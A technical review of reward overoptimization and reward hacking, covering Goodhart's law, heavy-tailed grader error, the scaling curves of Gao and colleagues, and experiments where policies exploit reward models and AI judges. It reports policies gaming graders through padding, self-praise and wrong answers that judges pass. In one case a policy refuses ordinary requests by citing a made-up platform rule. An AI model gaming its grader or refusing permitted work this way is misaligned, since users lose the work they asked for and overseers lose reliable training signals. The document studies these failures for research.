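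But with C at 97,000, keeping the loss below a tenth of a point requires an average error of about half a millionth of a point, which no realistic test set could measure. If C has no limit, any test error above zero leaves room for a class of bad outputs that is rare enough for the test to miss and overrated enough to dominate what the policy produces after optimization. This worst-case argument establishes that a grader with low test error can still ruin a policy, but not how often graders fitted to human judgments would do so.

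Some evidence suggests that test error is a better guide in practice than the worst case implies. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test error would hold up equally well under selection, whether that error resulted from a larger network or more data. They compared scores after best-of-1,000 sampling and found weak evidence for this. However, their reward models all had the same design and learned from the same source, and Ye and Benton's results suggest that equal test error is a less reliable sign of equal robustness across different kinds of grader.

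### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and learned exploits

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in naming four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a taller team, but not the best team, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. For a grader whose score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues derive that

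expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise have equal variance, an output that scores 4 points is on average worth 2. Selection disappoints, but choosing a higher score still gives a better output on average. In their experiments true quality eventually fell as the score kept rising, so noise of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation.

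Extremal effects appear when selection goes beyond the outputs on which score and quality were known to agree. The summariser that listed every name three times is an example, since people had preferred extra names only in ordinary summaries. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating rather than interpolating, and warns that the agreement can break down sharply and with little notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern in language-model training, where high scores accompany real quality early on but not under strong optimization.

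The causal effect can occur on ordinary outputs. If careful writers tend to write longer summaries, length will predict quality in the labels, but adding sentences to a careless summary won't correct its errors.

Adversarial effects occur when a policy adapts to the grader's faults. Wang and colleagues distinguish the simple amplification of surface features, such as length or flattery, from strategies for manipulating the grader itself. Simple amplification requires only updates that reinforce whatever the grader overrates, so the policy needs no model of the grader and no intention to deceive it.

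A policy can learn to exploit a grader's errors if they repeat. A frozen grader, which developers don't update during training, rewards the same behaviour by mistake every time, and the policy can learn that behaviour as easily as anything else that raises the score. Fresh random errors would roughly cancel over many episodes, though they would still harm best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest of n scores and so favours outputs that were overrated by chance.

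### When errors have heavy tails

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has focused on the size of the largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the grader's score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error. The answer depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Unlike human heights, earthquake damage and financial returns behave roughly this way.

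Suppose the grader's error on an output from the starting model exceeds t points with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average score, at a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15 nats. With errors above a million points, producing them in 1 of every 100,000 outputs gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing larger errors less often. True quality is light-tailed here, so such a small divergence can't change its average much. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t) instead, both policies would be about 10 nats from the starting model.

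Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when a policy gets an enormous score but has no more true quality than before training. Their theorem does not assume that error and quality are independent, but it proves only that policies with this outcome exist. Which policy training finds depends on the details of the process. They think it more likely that the KL divergence would grow large along with the score, which leaves room for real improvement.

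They also prove that lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Without independence, this can fail even when no tail is heavy. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution. Outputs of middling quality get errors with a wider spread than quality has, and all other outputs get none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest-scoring outputs are middling ones with large positive errors, and harder selection returns average quality to its starting level.

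Other work confirms that the effect of optimization depends heavily on the tails and on how error relates to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error and the goal are independent. In what they call the benign case, both are normally distributed and the goal has more variance than the error. The goal then keeps growing in proportion to the measure, even though their correlation among top scores falls to zero. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors tend to accompany low quality, selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum.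 A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example, so the thickness of the tail doesn't reliably predict how much harm optimization does.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model gave similar results on random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, though Starling's scores on random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate and found little to exploit. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gained two or three hundredths of a point in reward.

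This is fairly good news about those two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the researchers think future graders could have heavier tails. If reward models do have light tails, they also need to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Their best guess is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that lead a grader to overrate an output may also make it worse. Padding, for example, could plausibly raise an output's score while making it worse.

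Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, as rubric rewards between 0 and 1 do. But in the worked example, the bad class takes over even without a heavy tail. A cap helps instead by letting good outputs that reach the maximum tie with the overrated ones, so it offers little protection if few good outputs score that high.

### What training can reach

Defenders of amortized oversight can accept this mathematics and still doubt that it describes ordinary training. The formula for π* covers every possible output, but in reinforcement learning a policy is rewarded only for outputs it writes. The best string in the search by Kwa and colleagues had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under the chat model, so training from that model would never sample it, whatever its score.

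This rules out the wildest adversarial examples, and it is the main reason a grader that a dedicated attack can fool may still be good enough for training. It offers less protection against faults that are only moderately rare. The early story-writing experiments used about 2 million continuations. If a defect appeared in 1 in 100,000 samples from the starting model, it would be expected to turn up 20 times in that many samples. If it appeared in 1 in 10 billion, the chance of seeing it even once would be 0.02%.

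But the sampling odds change during training. Suppose 1 summary in 1,000 repeats a name, and the grader slightly overrates it. Training makes such summaries common, and some of them will repeat two names, or repeat one three times. If each added repetition raises the score a little, the policy can end up writing outputs that the starting model would almost never have written. The sampling argument is therefore weaker when a series of small score increases leads to the grader's mistakes than when those mistakes are isolated.

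A related reply is that training stops well short of the optimum. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, how strongly training reinforces a behaviour is proportional to how often the policy already shows it, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. A developer who stops early can therefore collect most of the common improvements before a rare mistake spreads. The amount of optimization may matter more than the exact form of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance, and Gao and colleagues likewise found that in their setting the penalty acted much like early stopping.

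So a flawed grader can be useful for a limited amount of training. But the developer has to know when to stop, and they can't tell from the grader's score, which rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a mistake. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the bad share from 18% to 97%, which suggests that the margin for error can be small. Stopping early also doesn't help with mistakes that were common from the start, because they spread along with the improvements.

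The alignment researcher Alex Turner raises a more fundamental objection, that good behaviour need not depend on a grader that has no mistakes for a search to find. He distinguishes wanting something from wanting a high evaluation of it. Someone who wants a million dollars could probably think of a way to become falsely convinced of having it, but has no reason to try it, since it wouldn't produce the money. Similarly, training might give an AI system a settled habit of writing accurate summaries. Such a system would not search for text that its old grader would overrate, and flaws in the grader that never came up in training would not affect it.

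Supporters of this view add that even deliberate selection is safe if the candidates come from a good source. One of them bet that if a model trained on faces generated 10,000 pictures, the five that a fallible face classifier scored highest would all be faces. By the same best-of-n arithmetic, the bet looks sound if far fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's pictures are meaningless patterns that fool the classifier.

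Critics answer that a capable system compares many plans, including unfamiliar ones. If its evaluation can't distinguish counterfeit money from real money, it may rate printing banknotes as an excellent way to get rich. Supporters reply that a system trained on ordinary ways of earning money would tend to propose more of those. The two sides disagree about how far a system will search beyond what worked in training, and developers have commercial reasons to want systems that find solutions nobody has tried.

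Turner's argument is persuasive against the claim that a grader must be right about every conceivable output, but it is much weaker as a defence of premise (3), which concerns the outputs that training produces. Reinforcement learning selects behaviour that scores well, whether or not the system is trying to score well. If the policy writes a padded summary and the grader overrates it, the update reinforces padding, which may become a genuine habit. For good habits to form, the grader has to be right about the outputs that appear while they are forming.

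Training may also make graders able to withstand more searching. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained a network that recognises handwritten digits on images an algorithm had altered to fool it. Fooling the trained network took larger changes, which often made sense to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. The essay takes such results as a sign that more training of this kind could remove many of the mistakes. One reader objected that the method requires knowing the right label for each altered image. A slightly altered 9 is still a 9, but nobody has a comparable rule for an unfamiliar essay or plan, so a person would have to read it and judge.

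## Reward models under heavy optimization

Researchers can find out how much harm a reward model's mistakes do in practice by training policies harder and harder against it and asking people to judge the results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) describes such an experiment. OpenAI trained a series of policies against an early version of its reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written.

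Labellers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their preference for the policy's summaries fell increasingly far below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. At that point premise (3) had plainly failed. For conspicuous defects, it matters whether a reader would have noticed them.

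### What the overoptimized summaries looked like

The researchers published eight summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the starting model. One summarizes a post by a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month without the landlord repairing it. It begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest is a complaint about the effect on the lease, a crudely worded demand that the landlord change his behaviour, and a final "pls halp".

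The other seven follow almost the same template, although the posts are about subjects as different as gymnastics, unemployment and a secretive girlfriend. All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the same vulgar insult and the word "pls". An attentive reader would reject any of them on sight and would notice the template after seeing two.

The researchers describe the summaries as long, low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of the post. Some also have faults that are harder to spot, because a reader would have to check the details against the post. Six of the eight mention an attempt at compromise, which none of the posters' own summaries do. One poster had been laid off almost a year earlier and was struggling to find motivation, but in the policy's summary, a "kid" is putting off the job search for "medical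 reasons".

If a summary has 50 tokens, a distance of 250 nats comes to 5 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token it chose about 150 times the probability the starting model did. The starting model would practically never have written these summaries, so a test set of its outputs could not have shown how the reward model would score them.

### The gains before the peak

The researchers trained these policies to test how far they could optimize against a reward model. The policies in their main results were much better and are some of the best evidence for amortized oversight. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate the posters. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter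 policy, 23% of the posters' summaries, and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size as the policy.

Some of this gain came from length, because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The reward model was also a much better target than ROUGE, the automatic metric it replaced, which measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in a reference summary. When the best of many summaries was picked by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when it was picked by the reward model. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by the trained policies, which is no better than chance.

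In this project, a grader built from human judgments did make a policy better by human standards. The researchers found where quality peaked by having people read summaries from each policy. This weakens an argument that defenders of amortized oversight can make, that developers only need to stop before the peak.

### Curves that rise and fall

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reference grader, a stronger model that stands in for human judgment. This was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers kept 10% of them for testing. They used the rest to train new reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against these smaller models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n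 sampling, and used the reference grader to measure whether the answers had really improved.

The reference score rose at first and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in the reference score over the starting model, in standard deviations of that score. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

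For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at ln d = α/β − 1, where the gain is β times d. The table shows the results for invented values, with α = 1 in both columns.

| KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.4 | Gain with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 nats | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 nats | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 nats | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 250 nats | −1.6 | 2.7 |

With β at 0.4, quality peaks at about 20 nats, and the policy reaches about 85% of its peak gain by 5 nats. Beyond about 148 nats, the policy is worse than the starting model. In the experiments, the reward model's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. At that rate, the score would more than triple between 20 and 250 nats, while true quality would fall from its peak to well below its starting level.

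A larger reward model helps most when a developer optimizes heavily. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was about the same for reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the models grew. As the second column shows, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example adds only 0.2 points at 5 nats, but it moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.8 points to 3.1.

More labels also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels made a substantial difference, but training on the same labels four times had no effect.

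A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy did not find the grader's mistakes faster, which is reassuring for developers who train ever larger policies. However, Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

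The reference grader may also have missed mistakes that a person would notice. The paper lists the answers that one reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the reference grader scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The reward model gave that sentence 0.90, while the reference grader correctly gave it −0.34. But from 30,000, the reward model picked a definition of a pothole, and the reference grader gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

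Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves. Still, the riddle shows how a reference grader can share a mistake with the reward models trained on its labels. People might see quality fall sooner or further than the curves suggest. The researchers acknowledged that different reward models might make correlated errors, and that their experiment left out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

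Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge outputs and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

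### Newer models, and more labels

The summarisation study and the work by Gao and colleagues used older models, from the GPT-3 generation, with at most about 13 billion parameters. More recent work finds the same basic problem. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe reward model scores that keep increasing while the policy's behaviour stops matching human preferences. They attribute this to the policy's outputs shifting away from the text the reward model was trained on.

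Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with recent models to find out how much additional labels help. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the reference grader and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and used the trained reward models to choose among them. They varied the strength of selection and recorded the highest average reference score that the chosen responses reached.

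That peak rose very slowly with the number of labeled comparisons, closely following the square root of that number's logarithm. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by 40%, and then doubling the number of comparisons would add less than 3%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the true percentages differ. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, which also implies quickly diminishing returns. The pattern held even when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

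Their theory explains why this might happen. It gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in the quality of responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, how far the policy may move sets the limit, and better labels can't raise it. Otherwise the labels set the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even someone who used them perfectly could only pick the best of the relevant responses. With normally distributed quality, the best of m responses beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln m).

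In practice, K should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of labels, because a larger K risks overoptimization and a smaller one misses possible improvement. This is discouraging for a developer who wants to collect human judgments once and then train much harder.

The theory is pessimistic in one respect. It treats the quality of each response as unrelated to that of every other, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas reward models are meant to generalise. But the experiment did test generalisation, since the prompts were new, and the gains still grew slowly. The more serious limitation is that Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that the chat model had already written. They did not train a policy, so nothing like the fridge summary could have appeared. They also had no people check the results.

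Developers also look for overoptimization with a second reward model. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one and monitored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can warn of overoptimization without new labels. But two reward models fitted to the same kind of data can easily make the same mistake, and then both scores rise together.

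Such shared mistakes can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A reader could notice the excess apologies without special expertise. Lambert gives further examples, including long, confident answers that aren't more helpful and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. He considers overoptimization unavoidable in training from human feedback because the reward is a learned model.

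Faults in released chat models are harder to interpret. In 2023, some models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) because the word sounded violent. People often said the cause was too much training on human feedback. Lambert thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate, because developers had also chosen the data and guidelines that set the balance between caution and usefulness. A grader that correctly applies an overcautious guideline has not made the kind of mistake that premise (3) concerns.

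One way to avoid the problem is to train without a reward model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a model may learn to exploit a neural reward model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check final answers and formatting. This works for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. For more general requests, DeepSeek still used reward models to capture human preferences when it trained R1.

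### When success and failure rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where measuring true quality during training and stopping when it fell would not have worked, although the curves above suggest this safeguard. They trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Sometimes it opened the upper drawer instead, which the researchers called a wrong-object failure. They identified these failures from the simulator's record of which drawer had moved, a record Robometer had no access to. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. For comparison, they also trained policies on the simulator's measure of task completion.

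| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

By the end of training against Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this, because that rate rose steadily.

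The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the fault either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was only 54%.

The overall figure averages both kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of failures before training. The rest were mostly attempts where the robot made little progress, and the published figures imply that Robometer ranked successes above these about 91% of the time. These easy cases made the reward model look accurate.

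Successes and wrong-object failures both became more common because they scored higher than the outcomes they replaced, which is also how an outcome spreads in the formula for penalised training. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far above the many attempts that achieved almost nothing, so training replaced those weak attempts with wrong-object failures as well as successes. Wrong-object failures could spread this way even if Robometer scored every success slightly higher.

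Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaced stacking the right cube. Before training, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more mistakes. The rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while training eliminated the mistake in the other two.

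The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The success rates, 17.5% and 20.0%, were too close to tell apart with so few trials.

The researchers found a remedy that needs no human labels. They re-rendered the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and scored the attempt on those images. An attempt that had only moved the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points. But someone had to know that the robot was moving the wrong objects before they could design this remedy.

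A person could have found that out by watching 20 videos of attempts made before training. About one attempt in seven opened the wrong drawer, so the videos had about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The starting model practically never wrote anything like the template in the overoptimized Reddit summaries, so a person could have discovered that template only by reading the policy's outputs during or after training.

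## Policies trained against AI judges

A reward model scores an output in a single step, whereas an AI judge can first reason in words about what the user asked for and whether the output provides it. If reward models fail because they respond to surface features, a judge that reasons before scoring might remain more accurate when a policy is trained against it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They followed Gao's design and used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can run, as the reference grader. It scored outputs from 0 to 9 on how well they carried out a user's instruction. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as smaller judges, using about 164,000 of these judgments.

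Some judges learned to give a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reason first. They imitated the reference grader's written reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scoring close to the grader. The researchers used the judges to train policies from three starting models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference grader scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

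### Similar agreement, different training

Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference grader rose at first and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the reference grader's scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

The researchers tried two remedies on the 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty did not prevent the exploitation at any of four strengths. Rubrics that the reference grader had written for each instruction did not prevent it either, although they made the judge slightly more accurate.

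Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges also earned near-perfect scores from the training judge, but this time their scores from the reference grader rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), the reference grader's scores still eventually declined.

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the reference grader on 738 ordinary outputs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. Here 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

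| Judge | Agreement before training | Reference scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the reference grader's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate the reference grader's | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the reference grader's | 89.3 | Rose |

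A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter one with rubrics, which policies later exploited. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but the reference scores of the policies trained against them moved in opposite directions.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens before each score. A version that wrote about 200 produced weaker policies on average, and policies trained against a version that wrote about 43 severely exploited it. Long reasoning requires a lot of compute, and running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policies.

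### High scores for refusing the task

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing the tasks, although the reference grader's scores alone suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. The policy answered ordinary requests with a refusal, a claim that the platform's rules forbade the request, a made-up rule to that effect, and praise for its own refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. If those outputs were a random sample, at least 97% of the policy's outputs probably followed the pattern.

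In a published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal full marks. Its instructions already warned against outputs designed to win high scores, because a preliminary experiment had produced some. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times with this pattern in mind, but the reference grader still failed to detect it.

The policy also did well on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much more capable o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its outputs added requirements that the user had never set,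 and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

Anyone who asked for an essay and got a refusal would have noticed, so premise (1) held here and premise (3) failed. The training judge, the reference grader and GPT-4.1 all passed the refusals, but their failures were not independent, because the training judge had learned to copy the reference grader's reasoning and OpenAI built both the reference grader and GPT-4.1. The Arena-Hard result is more worrying because that benchmark used a different model, different instructions and a different form of grading.

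Liu and colleagues think the reasoning judges looked better because the reference grader's reasoning gave them more detailed supervision than scores alone. The refusals also suggest a second explanation. A judge that copies this reasoning probably copies some of its mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes raises both the judge's score and the reference score. A judge that learned only from scores has more mistakes of its own, and exploiting those lowers the reference score. The rising curves may therefore partly reflect how closely the judge's mistakes matched the reference grader's.

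The experiment used small policies and a single family of judges, and the paper documents the refusals in detail only for the Llama policy. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard. The reference grader was unreliable, so its scores can't establish whether the policies really improved before the refusals appeared.

The judges used no human labels, so the result doesn't directly show how judges trained on human verdicts would perform. People would have marked the refusals down if they had seen them. But the labelled outputs came from existing models and probably included few or no refusals of this kind, so judges would have learned little about them from human labels.

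### Faults that judges share

A developer could add judges from other companies in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics, where software can check the answers. Zhou trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts, without access to correct answers and with their reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, so by the end at least 74% of the answers were wrong but still passed.

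The wrong answers also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families, and judges with up to 14 billion parameters. When Zhou counted an answer as accepted only if judges from all three families accepted it, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training directly against the combined verdict didn't solve the problem. A different reward, designed to stop the proposed answer from anchoring the judge, kept the false acceptance rate at zero.

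In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that larger judges are harder to hack. Wang trained two small policies on similar problems, across 12 pairings of a policy with a frozen judge. The judges replied yes or no, without reasoning or access to the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters) with three Qwen2.5 judges.

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Correct answers, before and after training |
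|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge limited the damage but didn't help the policy solve more problems. The judge may not have been the cause, since rewarding correct answers directly gave this policy no detectable gain either. For the larger policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters, direct reward raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised it by more than 3.7 points at any stage.

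Most of these mistakes are harder to spot than a refusal. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A reader who skimmed the solution might miss the error. These mathematical results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length.

Every 20 steps during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A growing gap between the two scores is the warning sign, since a fixed bias in either judge would keep the gap constant. This check would have missed the refusals in Liu's experiment, where both scores rose together. *Rubric Dropout* also cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

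A benchmark with an AI judge can miss damage in the same way. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known faults to a judge by giving a bonus to outputs with a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. Policies exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. They learned to exploit it sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training, and a developer would have least reason to suspect the feature in those cases.

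One policy in the study learned to praise its own answers. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the habits the policy learned happened to suit Arena-Hard's AI judge.

### Training that worked

Many policies trained with AI judges improve. When the same researchers left out the planted bonus, their policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, rose from 42.8 to 47.4. Its score on a general writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1, so the gain may have been limited to the subject it trained on.

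A policy may also fail to exploit a judge that has serious faults. AI judges sometimes pass nearly empty answers, but a policy may rarely write them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) checked 174,760 answers that a small model gave to mathematics problems and found only 19 that fitted any of 14 known patterns of this kind. In three runs from a starting policy without planted examples, training against a vulnerable judge for 300 steps led to no exploitation.

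The researchers then added the patterns to the policy's earlier training data, so that about a quarter of the examples contained them. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs, but never with the most robust judge or on easy problems.

Difficulty matters because the training algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. If it accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one it accepts, so training reinforces it strongly.

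Lyu and colleagues could predict which pattern a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy wrote each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 runs with exploitation, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of its vulnerability. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was vulnerable in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was vulnerable in only one.

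These results support the defenders' argument that training can't reinforce what a policy never writes, but only for one small policy and fairly short runs. In Liu's experiment, reference scores started to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and nobody had planted the refusals.

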